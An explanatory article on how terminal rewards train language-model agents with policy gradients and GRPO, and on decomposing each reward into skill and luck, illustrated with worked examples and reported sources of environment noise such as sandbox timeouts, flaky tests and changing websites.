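# Separating skill from luck when AI agents are trained in unpredictable environments

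## How one final score trains an agent

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns. It calls tools, edits files, browses the web or talks to a user, then uses the result to choose its next step. Reinforcement learning is a central part of training such agents. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an optimiser changes the model to make behaviour that scored well more likely.

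An agent is usually scored once, after its last turn. The score depends on what the agent did, but also on things outside its control, such as server timeouts, tests that pass only some of the time, and web pages that have changed since the day before. A careless attempt can therefore score well and a careful one badly, and the optimiser, which receives only the score, uses both results without correcting for luck. To separate skill from luck in the score, we first need to know how training uses it to change the model.

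### One task, start to finish

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop at the Chinese developer DeepSeek in three stages. First, the agent produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). A program then computes a reward from evidence such as exit codes and test results. Finally, the learning algorithm uses the collected rollouts and rewards to update the model's parameters, and the loop repeats.

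*OriGent* (Cui, Zhou and Zhuo, 2026) builds training tasks from past code changes in public hardware-engineering repositories. One task involves a component that sends a fixed string of bytes over USB. If the string is "HELLO, WORLD" and transmission should start at position 2, counting from zero, the first byte sent should be L, but the buggy code sends H. The agent receives a description of this fault and a sandbox containing the code as it was before the repair.

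It then works in turns. *ECHO* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a command line, sets out the usual mechanics: the model writes a command, the surrounding program runs it and appends the output to a transcript, and the model conditions on the whole transcript when it writes the next command. For the USB fault, a plausible rollout opens the source file, runs a simulation, finds the stray H, changes a few lines, simulates again and stops. Two tests follow. One starts transmission at position 2 and checks for L. The other starts at position 0, keeps the receiver unready for three clock cycles, and checks that H stays in place and E comes next. The reward is 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise. (This repository supplied demonstrations for an earlier training stage; the 2,163 reinforcement-learning tasks came from 23 other repositories and have the same format.)

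That single number at the end is the terminal reward for the whole rollout. The agent earns nothing separately for intermediate steps such as opening the right file or running a sensible simulation. The reward doesn't have to be 0 or 1. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) used partial credit. An agent that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks gets 0.25, but one that satisfies all 12 and breaks even one test of existing behaviour gets 0.

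### From a reward to a change in the model

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy gives the probability of each possible next piece of text, given the transcript so far. Training adjusts the parameters that determine those probabilities. For any action the agent took, the trainer can compute the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable in the same situation. This direction is the gradient of the action's log-probability. Statisticians call this gradient the *score* of the action, but it is unrelated to the score that the tests award.

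The policy gradient is a recipe for using these directions. For every action in a rollout, move the parameters along the action's score, by an amount proportional to the action's advantage: how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average at that point. If the advantage is negative, move the other way. In symbols,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;A_t\right].$$

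Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J(\theta)$ for the expected terminal reward, $a_t$ for the action at turn $t$, $h_t$ for the history up to that turn, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $A_t$ for the advantage. The expectation is over all possible rollouts, and the trainer estimates it by averaging over the rollouts it has actually run. An action can be a whole message containing thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model generates one at a time). *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score of such an action is the sum of its tokens' scores.

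The environment's probabilities do not appear inside the brackets. The chance of a particular rollout is a long product: the policy's probability for the first action, the environment's probability for its response, the policy's probability for the second action, and so on. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Ren and colleagues assume, as is standard, that the environment's behaviour does not depend on $\theta$, so the environment's terms have zero gradient and drop out of the scores. The trainer therefore does not need to know how likely the server was to time out, and the method works even on browsers and circuit simulators whose behaviour no one could write down as a probability distribution. The environment's random draws still affect the reward, however, and the trainer uses the reward to estimate $A_t$.

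The exact advantage of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is $A(h,a)=Q(h,a)-V(h)$, where $V(h)$ is the expected terminal reward when the agent continues from $h$, and $Q(h,a)$ is the expected terminal reward when it first takes $a$ and then continues. Both are averages over everything that might happen afterwards, including the agent's own later choices and the environment's responses. A trainer doesn't have these averages, only the terminal reward from a single rollout. That reward is an estimate of $Q(h,a)$ that is correct on average but very noisy.

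### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

The simplest estimate of the gradient multiplies every score by the raw reward $R$. The usual improvement is to subtract a baseline $b$, ideally the reward expected in the circumstances, and to multiply by $R-b$ instead. It isn't obvious that this is allowed. But as long as $b$ does not depend on the action, the subtraction changes nothing on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\big]=b\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}$$

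$$=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all actions add up to one whatever the parameters are, so raising some means lowering others, and pushing equally on all of them has no effect on average. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) credits this result to Ronald Williams's work in the 1980s. The baseline can vary with the task, the history, or anything else that is independent of the action given the history.

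The baseline changes how widely the gradient estimates scatter, but not their average. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions with probability ½ each, where the good one always earns 1 and the bad one always earns 0. Let the policy have one parameter, with a score of +0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad. Without a baseline, the estimated gradient is 0.5 when the agent chooses well and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, which is the expected reward, a good choice gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a bad one gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every sample equals the true average. In real tasks some scatter remains, but the expected reward is still a good baseline because, according to *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it brings the variance almost as low as any baseline can.

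### Group-relative training

The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the model being trained, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources because it doesn't use a second network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. GRPO subtracts this baseline from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

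Suppose the agent attempts one task four times, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.75. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.0625 three times and 0.5625 once, which add up to 0.75. Dividing by three, one less than the number of attempts, gives a sample variance of 0.25. The sample standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.5.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
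|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |

Some implementations divide the sum of the squared deviations by four rather than three, which would make the advantages about +0.58 and −1.73. Cui and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation and use the values in the third column as the advantages.

The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, so it is not strictly independent of the rollout's actions, and the proof above does not quite apply. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this is harmless. Subtracting the average of the other rollouts, which is a legitimate baseline, gives a result that differs from the mean-centred version only by a constant factor. For rollout 3, the others average 1, so the difference is −1, and three quarters of that is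 −0.75, as in the table. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, does change what training maximises, because it gives extra weight to tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. This is common on hard tasks. Mehta and colleagues calculate that, with eight rollouts per group, it happens in 43% of groups at a 10% success rate and 66% at a 5% success rate. Cui and colleagues therefore discard these groups and sample more tasks until they have 64 groups of eight rollouts with mixed rewards for each update.

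### One number for hundreds of actions

Every action in a rollout receives the same advantage. In the example, each command, edit and line of reasoning in rollout 3 gets −1.5, and each one in the other three rollouts gets +0.5. Tool outputs get no advantage because the agent did not write them. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

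This crude rule can teach an agent because of averaging. An action that helps turns up more often in good rollouts than in bad ones, so the pushes on it add up over many groups. If an action doesn't affect the outcome, it turns up about as often in both, and the pushes roughly cancel. Cui and colleagues trained their agent with 51 updates of 512 rollouts each, about 26,000 rollouts in all, and the share of test tasks it solved rose from 66.8% to 74.2%.

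The cancelling takes longer when one score covers more actions, and by 2026 it often covers a great many. In that same run, the rollouts used for training averaged 241 turns over the first five updates and 293 over the last five. On the test tasks, the finished agent averaged 222 turns, 314 tool calls and about 182,000 generated tokens. These rollouts are at the long end of what has been reported. *Interlock* (2026) reports a mean of 28 turns and 42 tool calls for its agents' rollouts, and *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that most of the set-ups it measured averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task, several of them with extreme outliers. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded medians of about 40 turns for a model with 30 billion parameters and a little over 70 for one with 550 billion. Training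 can also shorten rollouts. The agent that Mehta and colleagues trained went from a median of 150 steps to 98 on one coding benchmark. Huang and colleagues reported that container sandboxes lasted a median of 17 minutes, and that one in a hundred lasted more than three hours.

### Two sources of chance

Rollouts of the same task differ for two reasons. First, the policy draws each token at random from its probabilities, so it may open one file in one attempt and a different file in the next. This randomness is deliberate, because without variation there would be nothing to compare. Second, the environment is also random, so a download may complete in one attempt and fail in the next, a search may return different results, and a simulated user may phrase a reply differently.

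When a language model only has to answer a maths problem, the next state is the old text plus the new token. All the randomness therefore comes from the policy, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. If the answer-checker is reliable and one attempt earns 1 while another earns 0, the model must have written something different. GRPO was developed for problems of this kind.

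That inference fails for an agent. Rollout 3 in the table may have earned its 0 because the agent edited the wrong file. Or the agent may have made the same repair as in rollout 1, but then a simulation hung and time ran out. In both cases, the reward is 0, the advantage is −1.5, and training makes every action in the rollout less likely by the same rule. Cui and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues both discard groups in which the infrastructure aborted a rollout. But this filter doesn't remove rollouts that ran to the end and failed through bad luck or succeeded through good luck.

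## What counts as skill and what counts as luck

Two standard methods separate skill from luck in an agent's rewards. The first divides the reward from a single rollout between the agent's choices and the environment's responses. The second divides the variance in reward across many rollouts of the same task between the same two sources. The methods measure different things, and for some tasks they give opposite results.

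To illustrate both skill and luck, suppose an agent has to refund a customer with a tool that fails with probability 0.3. If the call works, the agent finishes and earns 1. If the call fails, the agent retries half the time, which always works, and gives up the other half, earning 0. The agent therefore succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

### Dividing the reward of a single rollout

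Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat the environment as a second player, called nature. In each turn, the agent chooses an action, then nature draws what happens next from the environment's fixed probabilities. Nature's moves raise or lower the reward the agent can expect, so they have advantages in the same sense as the agent's moves do, even though nature has no goal.

To derive the decomposition, follow the expected reward through a rollout. Before the agent acts at turn $t$, the expected reward is $V(h_t)$. Once the agent has chosen $a_t$, but before the environment responds, it is $Q(h_t,a_t)$. After the response, the history has grown to $h_{t+1}$ and the expected reward is $V(h_{t+1})$. The change over the whole turn splits in two:

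$$V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)=\underbrace{Q(h_t,a_t)-V(h_t)}_{A_t}+\underbrace{V(h_{t+1})-Q(h_t,a_t)}_{B_t}.$$

$A_t$ is the agent's advantage, as before. $B_t$ is nature's advantage, which is how much better nature's response was for the agent than the average response to the same action.

Now add up the changes over all turns. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last values remain. Once the rollout is over and has its grade, there is nothing left to average over, so the last value is simply the reward $R$. Therefore

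$$R=V(h_0)+\sum_{t}A_t+\sum_{t}B_t.$$

In every rollout, the reward exactly equals the expected reward at the start, plus the agent's advantages (skill), plus nature's advantages (luck).

Pan and Schölkopf allow a reward at every step and discount later ones. With one terminal reward and no discounting, their formula reduces to this one. They also assume the reward is a fixed function of state and action, so if a grader makes random mistakes, its verdict has to count as nature's last move. If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct solutions, a correct solution has an expected reward of 0.9 just before grading. A wrongful rejection then counts as −0.9 of luck, and an acceptance as +0.1.

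If the environment has no randomness, as with a maths problem and a reliable checker, every $B_t$ is zero.

In the refund example, the expected reward starts at 0.85. At first the agent can only call the tool, so this action has an advantage of 0. If the tool works, the expected reward rises to 1, which is +0.15 of luck. If it fails, the expected reward drops to 0.5, which is −0.35. Retrying then raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1, and giving up lowers it to 0, so these choices are worth +0.5 and −0.5 of skill.

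| What happens | Probability | Expected at start | Luck | Skill | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool works | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| Tool fails, agent retries | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.35 | +0.50 | 1 |
| Tool fails, agent gives up | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.35 | −0.50 | 0 |

The first two rollouts earn the same reward, although the agent faced no difficulty in one and recovered from a failure in the other.

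Game players used this idea long before language-model agents existed. In *A Measure of Luck*, Zare (2000) defined the luck of a backgammon roll as the player's expected result after the roll minus the expected result before it, and noted that the outcome of a match equals net luck plus the net difference in skill. The program GNU Backgammon marks a roll "very lucky" if it leaves the player more than 0.6 points better off than the average roll would. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling) divides a poker player's winnings into skill, luck and position, where position is the value of the player's seat before any cards are dealt.

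### Luck averages to zero

In the table, good luck adds 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 to the average reward and bad luck subtracts 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. The two amounts cancel because nature's advantages measure each response against the average response. They would also cancel for any other agent, since nature draws from the same probabilities whoever is acting.

Pan and Schölkopf point out that a well-known result about policy improvement follows immediately. If we sample rollouts from a new policy but compute the advantages with the old policy's values, luck averages to zero, so the new policy's expected reward equals the old policy's plus the average sum of the agent's advantages. For example, a new agent that always retries gets an advantage of +0.5 in the 30% of rollouts where the tool fails. This adds 0.15 to the old policy's expected reward of 0.85, which gives the correct success rate of 1.

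Because luck averages to zero, an evaluator can subtract it from an agent's results without biasing them. But nobody knows the exact values needed to calculate luck in a realistic task. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (2006), proved that a rough guess at the values is enough, as long as the evaluator knows the true probabilities of the chance events and uses them to centre each luck term on zero. A poor guess removes less noise but introduces no bias.

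Pluribus, a poker program, lost money overall in a match against human professionals, but a luck-corrected analysis showed that it was the stronger player, as Kim and Sandholm (2026) recall in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. They also show that the method can go wrong if the guessed values are tuned on the same hands that are being evaluated. When they did this with 10,000 hands, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds (the larger of the game's forced bets) per hand. Poker players regard even a tenth of a big blind per hand as an immense win rate, and the players can't all have won, because one player's winnings are another's losses. By tuning the values differently, Kim and Sandholm could make the same player a statistically significant winner or loser. The evaluator therefore has to fix the values before looking at the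 results.

Someone training a language-model agent usually doesn't know the probability that a web page will change or a server will hang, whereas a poker analyst knows what is in the deck. So although the decomposition defines the luck in a rollout exactly, in practice the trainer has to estimate it.

### Dividing the variance across rollouts

The other approach doesn't need a value for every turn. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) begins with the environment schedule $\omega$, which is all the random draws the environment makes in one rollout, such as which calls fail and whether the grader errs. The agent's own sampling is independent of the schedule, and the two together determine the reward.

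Imagine fixing one schedule and running the agent under it many times. The average reward, $\mathbb{E}[R\mid\omega]$, will be high for easy schedules and low for hard ones. How much these averages vary from schedule to schedule is the part of the variance that the schedule explains. The variance that remains among rollouts with the same schedule, averaged over schedules, is the rest:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\omega}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\omega]\big)}_{\text{schedule}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big(\mathrm{Var}[R\mid\omega]\big)}_{\text{rest}}.$$

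Sakib defines the luck share as the schedule's part divided by the total, so it runs from 0 to 1. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, had already applied the same split to games, with the order of the deck in place of the schedule.

Only two schedules matter in the refund task. When the tool works, the reward is always 1. When it fails, the agent earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the average reward is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. The tool works with probability 0.7, so the overall average is 0.85. Differences between the schedules contribute 0.7 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.35² = 0.0525 to the variance, and variation in the reward when the tool fails contributes 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The total variance is 0.1275, so the luck share is 0.0525 / 0.1275, or about 0.41.

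### The same tool, different agents

Now keep the tool as it is, failing 30% of the time, and change only how often the agent retries.

| Chance of retrying | Expected success | Luck of a failure | Schedule variance | Rest | Luck share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.2100 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | −0.63 | 0.1701 | 0.0270 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 0.0525 | 0.0750 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | −0.07 | 0.0021 | 0.0270 | 0.07 |
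| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

If an agent never retries, its outcome depends entirely on the tool, so the luck share is 1. An agent that always retries succeeds every time, so there is no variance to divide between skill and luck. A tool failure that lowers the first agent's result by 0.7 has no effect on the second agent's result.

We can't say how much luck a task contains without saying which agent is attempting it. *Ludometrics* (2018), a paper on measuring luck in games, similarly states that game results alone can't separate the luck inherent in a game from the luck that shows up in a particular population of players.

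Training changes the policy and therefore the luck share, which can rise or fall. In the table, the share falls as the agent improves because the agent is learning to recover from the fault that causes the variation. If it instead learned to avoid mistakes unrelated to the tool, the faults would make up more of the remaining variance and the share would rise. In Sakib's experiments with a simulated back office, the share rose from 0.33–0.38 before training to 0.44–0.53 afterwards.

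### Why the rest is not pure skill

According to Sakib, whether a fault does any damage can depend on what the policy does next. The part outside the luck share therefore includes an interaction between the policy and the environment, so Sakib warns against simply labelling the two parts "luck" and "skill".

The refund example shows how large this interaction can be. Suppose the agent, which retries half the time, tosses its coin before it calls the tool. It then already knows whether it would retry after a failure, and there are four combinations:

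| | Would retry | Would give up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool works (0.7) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool fails (0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

Averaged over whether the tool works or fails, a "retry" coin is worth 1 and a "give up" coin 0.7. The coin by itself explains only the variance of these two averages, which is 0.0225. The variance left after accounting for the tool alone is 0.075. The other 0.0525, or 70% of that, comes from the interaction between the coin and the tool, because the coin matters only when the tool fails.

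"Skill" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. All the rollouts in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so they differ only in which actions the policy happened to sample, not in ability. The agent in the example gets +0.5 of skill when its coin comes up "retry", which an onlooker might reasonably call lucky as well. Cloud and Laber make a similar point about rock-paper-scissors. The game has no dice or cards, so none of the variance comes from chance events, but it looks like a game of luck when both players choose at random. To measure skill as ability, they had to consider a population of players with different skill ratings and ask how much of the variance those ratings explained.

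People seem to use the broader meaning when they give credit. In the experiments reported in *Lucky or clever?* (Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, 2018), whether an unexpected action earned someone more or less credit depended on what it indicated about their future performance. For training, though, the narrow meaning is the useful one, because the optimiser is supposed to find the good actions among those the policy sampled and make them more likely, even if the policy chose them by chance.

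### A lottery ticket

Pan and Schölkopf open their paper with two people who buy lottery tickets, only one of whom wins. Suppose one of 1,000 numbers wins a reward of 1. Every number has the same chance, so choosing one contributes 0 skill. The winner's luck is +0.999 and each loser's is −0.001, which fits the common intuition that lottery results come from luck.

The luck share is a stranger measure because it depends on how the agent picks its number, even when the lottery and the odds stay the same. If the agent always plays number 7, its reward depends only on the draw, and the luck share is 1. If it picks at random, its average reward is 0.001 whichever number comes up, so the schedule explains none of the variance and the luck share is 0. Cloud and Laber likewise found that the chance component is zero for a player who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors against a chance opponent,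 even though the result seems like pure chance to the player. The luck share would also be 0 for an agent that tries one of ten download servers at random when only one is up.

This happens because the luck share counts only those effects of the schedule that survive averaging over the agent's choices. The agent's sampling is independent of the schedule, so its advantages average to zero under any given schedule. What remains is the average of nature's advantages:

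$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid\omega]-V(h_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t B_t\;\Big|\;\omega\Big].$$

Averaging can shrink a variance but can't increase it, so the schedule's part of the variance is never larger than the variance of the luck in individual rollouts, and it can be much smaller. The two are equal in the refund task, because the tool works or fails before the agent has made any random choice. A high luck share therefore means that luck matters a great deal, but luck can matter that much even when the share is low.

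Poker shows roughly how far apart the two measures can be. Cloud and Laber analysed 150,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker between people and the program DeepStack, and estimated that the cards typically explained between 0% and 2% of the variance in profit per hand. For the same form of poker, Kim and Sandholm report that White and Bowling's luck correction reduced the standard deviation by up to 23%, which is equivalent to removing about 41% of the variance. In principle, such a correction can't remove more variance than luck contributes, so luck must have accounted for at least that much. The figures are not strictly comparable, because White and Bowling used hands played only between computer programs, and Cloud and Laber's estimate comes from a neural network, which would understate the share if it failed to learn some of the cards' effects. Still, the difference is in the direction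 expected from the mathematics.

### Good gambles that lose and bad gambles that win

Suppose an agent has to fetch a file from one of two servers. One responds to 90% of requests and the other to 50%. The agent gets one attempt and chooses each server half the time, so its expected reward is 0.7. Choosing the better server counts as +0.2 of skill, and choosing the worse one counts as −0.2.

| Choice | Result | Skill | Luck | Reward |
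|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better server | Responds | +0.2 | +0.1 | 1 |
| Better server | Fails | +0.2 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Worse server | Responds | −0.2 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Worse server | Fails | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The skill column depends on the choice, not its outcome. Zinkevich and colleagues use a poker hand to argue for judging this way. Alice holds a pair of jacks and Bob a six and a five. The first three shared cards include two sixes, which gives Bob three of a kind. Alice bets well while she is ahead, and on the last round she checks and calls where most players would bet, which saves her a large bet. Bob wins nine small bets, but Zinkevich and colleagues conclude that Alice outplayed him and lost because of the cards.

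Most people would agree if someone took them through the hand, but their first reaction is often different. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, and everything the decision maker had known. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it had turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated one of these experiments with 692 participants, who also considered the outcome more relevant to the quality of the decision when the outcome was good. Lewis and Simmons (2019) state the general finding that people judge wise decisions harshly when they fail and unwise decisions kindly when they succeed. The decomposition corrects this bias, so its disagreement with people's first reaction counts in its favour.

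In the table, a success through the worse server counts as +0.5 of luck, and one through the better server as only +0.1. Ordinary judgement is similar in this respect. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a study in which participants read about a university president deciding whether to cancel a controversial speaker's talk. When the president let the talk go ahead and all went well, participants who disagreed with the decision attributed the good result to luck, while those who thought it right did not.

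The luck share is again lower than the luck in individual rollouts. If the two servers fail independently, luck accounts for 81% of the variance in the table, but the luck share is only 0.40. This is because each schedule includes a draw for both servers, while the agent calls only one.

### A fault the agent could have survived

In the earlier example, the refund agent gives up after a tool failure, and its reward falls from an expected 0.85 to 0. Of that drop, 0.35 counts as bad luck and 0.5 as bad play. Many people would put more of the blame on the agent, since a retry always works and the failure need not have lowered the reward at all.

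They would be using a different standard, the one Zare uses for backgammon. Zare measures luck by assuming that the player makes the best possible move after every roll. With the best play, the refund agent always succeeds, so the expected reward is 1 both before and after the failure. The failure therefore has no effect on the expected reward, and giving up accounts for the whole loss of 1. Under Zare's standard, a player's error never counts as bad luck. But the standard requires knowledge of the best play, which a trainer doesn't have. The policy gradient also requires advantages measured against the current policy's average result, so Pan and Schölkopf's version is the one that fits training.

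Measured that way, blame depends on the agent's habits. If an agent that retries 90% of the time gives up after a failure, 0.07 of its loss is luck and 0.9 is bad play. For an agent that retries 10% of the time, the same choice counts as 0.63 luck and 0.1 bad play. People judge each other in a similar way. In *Blame the skilled*, Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado found that participants assessing teams of darts players blamed skilled players more than unskilled ones for losses. In a model that Lagnado and Tenenbaum helped to develop, people give credit or blame by comparing what they expected of someone before an action with what they expect after seeing it, which is close to subtracting a baseline.

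The definition conflicts most clearly with ordinary judgement in the extreme case of an agent that never retries. When this agent gives up, its skill term is exactly 0, and its entire loss of 0.7 counts as bad luck. An observer who knows that a retry would have worked would instead blame the agent's habit of giving up. But an advantage can only compare an action with the others that the policy sometimes takes. Someone who trained this agent on its own rollouts would never see a retry, and nothing in the rewards would indicate that the failures were avoidable.

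### An agent that chose the unreliable tool

Finally, suppose there is a second refund tool that never fails, and the agent picks each tool half the time. As before, it retries after half of the failures. Its expected reward is 0.85 with the unreliable tool and 1 with the reliable one, for an average of 0.925. Picking the unreliable tool is therefore worth −0.075 of skill. If the tool then fails and the agent gives up, the account is

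$$0.925-0.075-0.35-0.5=0.$$

The failure itself still counts as −0.35 of bad luck, although the agent could have avoided any risk of it. A person who chose a tool known to be flaky would get little sympathy for blaming luck, but under this definition the agent loses 0.075 every time it picks the tool, including the 70% of cases in which the tool works, because it takes a needless risk each time. By the same principle, Alice wasn't penalized when her good play lost, so it would be inconsistent to reject the principle here. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) proposes a counterfactual definition of credit. Such a definition can attribute more of a particular failure to the choice, because it considers what a different action would have earned in the same outside circumstances.

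The luck share here also depends partly on the agent's choices. It was 0.41 when the agent had only the unreliable tool, and is 0.19 when it uses that tool half the time. An agent that always picked the reliable tool would have no variance to explain.

The definition fits ordinary judgement worst when the agent can't tell the two tools apart. The values in the decomposition are averages over what the environment really does, not over what the agent has reason to expect, so choosing the unreliable tool still counts as −0.075 of skill, even though most people wouldn't blame an agent for a risk it couldn't have known about. This is an advantage for training, because the agent can learn to pick the other tool if it is penalised whenever it picks the unreliable one.

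## Where the randomness comes from and how large it is

We chose the refund tool's 30% failure rate in the earlier examples. In a real environment, the failure rate isn't known in advance, and failures have many causes. Some come from transition noise, the randomness in how the environment responds during a rollout. For example, a command may time out. Others come from outcome noise, the randomness in how a grader scores a finished rollout. For example, a test may reject a repair that it would have accepted a minute earlier.

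### Tools and sandboxes

A coding agent's sandbox usually shares processors, memory, disks and a network with many others. When the machine is busy, commands slow down and may exceed a time limit they would normally meet. If a program needs more memory than the sandbox allows, the operating system kills it. A sandbox can also lose its connection or fail to start. *ClawGym II* (2026), a paper on training agents in remote sandboxes, calls such failures unavoidable and unrelated to the policy. It also reports that, in rare cases, the software that extracts tool calls from the model's text cut off a call the model had written correctly.

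According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), early training runs of a coding model often crashed, and its developers first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. They then audited a sample of early rollouts and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Some of these failures may not have changed the reward, since an agent can recover from a failed command. Timeouts invalidated 6–7% of all rollouts because the disks were about 95% full at peak times and the machines were almost constantly clearing space. After the developers fixed the disk problem, timeouts invalidated less than 1% of rollouts.

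Other systems have lower reported failure rates. In *Sandman* (2026), a sandbox service for training was available for at least 99.7% of about 81,000 attempts in one campaign. In another, availability was conservatively estimated at 96.7%, and nearly all the logged failures were refusals to create a sandbox. Such failures are easy to recognise because the agent never acts. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, examined 746 failed trials and found that 141 (19%) had crashed before the agent's first step. Anyone looking only at the scores would have attributed these crashes to the agent.

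Timeouts during the work are harder to interpret, because a timeout looks the same whether the agent chose a slow method or was running on a slow machine. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of failed trials on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, ended at the time limit. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another, but most of that gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long. Much of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in speed.

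The choice of execution system matters more when the time limit is tighter. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) ran the same solutions in two execution systems. The results were close with a limit of 10 seconds, but at 0.1 seconds one system passed many more solutions because it measured much shorter running times for the same programs.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the effect of resources more directly by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Scores differed by up to 6 percentage points. Buchanan and colleagues cite a similar figure from the developer Z.ai, which saw Claude Opus 4.5's score shift by 5.5 points after it repaired the benchmark's environments. Both figures compare settings, so they don't measure how much results vary by chance within a single setting. But they show that many rollouts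 run close enough to a limit for it to matter, and a brief spike in memory use can then decide the outcome. In some tasks even the reference solution reached its memory or disk limit, so Buchanan and colleagues raised such limits to at least about 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed.

### Tests that pass only sometimes

Programmers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code. A test may be flaky because it assumes that a database returns rows in a particular order, waits a fixed time for a background job that occasionally takes longer, or downloads a file from a server that is sometimes down. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) reports that 2–4% of tests were flaky in datasets that researchers labelled by running each test repeatedly.

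How often a flaky test fails depends on where it runs. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests on different hardware, all of which an earlier study had found to be flaky. Only 62 gave differing results across runs. Another 61 passed every time in up to 100 runs, one failed every time, and the remaining 13 ran too few times to tell.

Rare test failures are easy to miss. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) ran each test 30 times, which is similar to what the software company SAP does. A test that fails 1% of the time has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of passing all 30 runs. But small failure rates add up when a grader requires every test to pass. If a task has 50 tests and each fails independently 0.1% of the time, the grader will reject about 5% of correct solutions.

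### Live web pages

A browsing agent may work on real websites, which change without notice. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) re-examined existing web tasks to build a new benchmark and found that 47% were impossible or had outdated reference solutions. *Fara-7B* (2025) reports removing about 48 impossible tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark and giving another 50 new dates because the original dates had passed. In *WebFovea* (2026), 13 of 100 public tasks had reference answers that no longer matched the site or that defined the quantity differently, and 16 tasks involved sites that the agent couldn't reach from the researchers' network.

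Websites may also try to keep automated visitors out by requiring a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to show that the visitor is human), limiting the rate of requests or refusing access. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) found that some evaluations counted these blocks as failures while others didn't mention them, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

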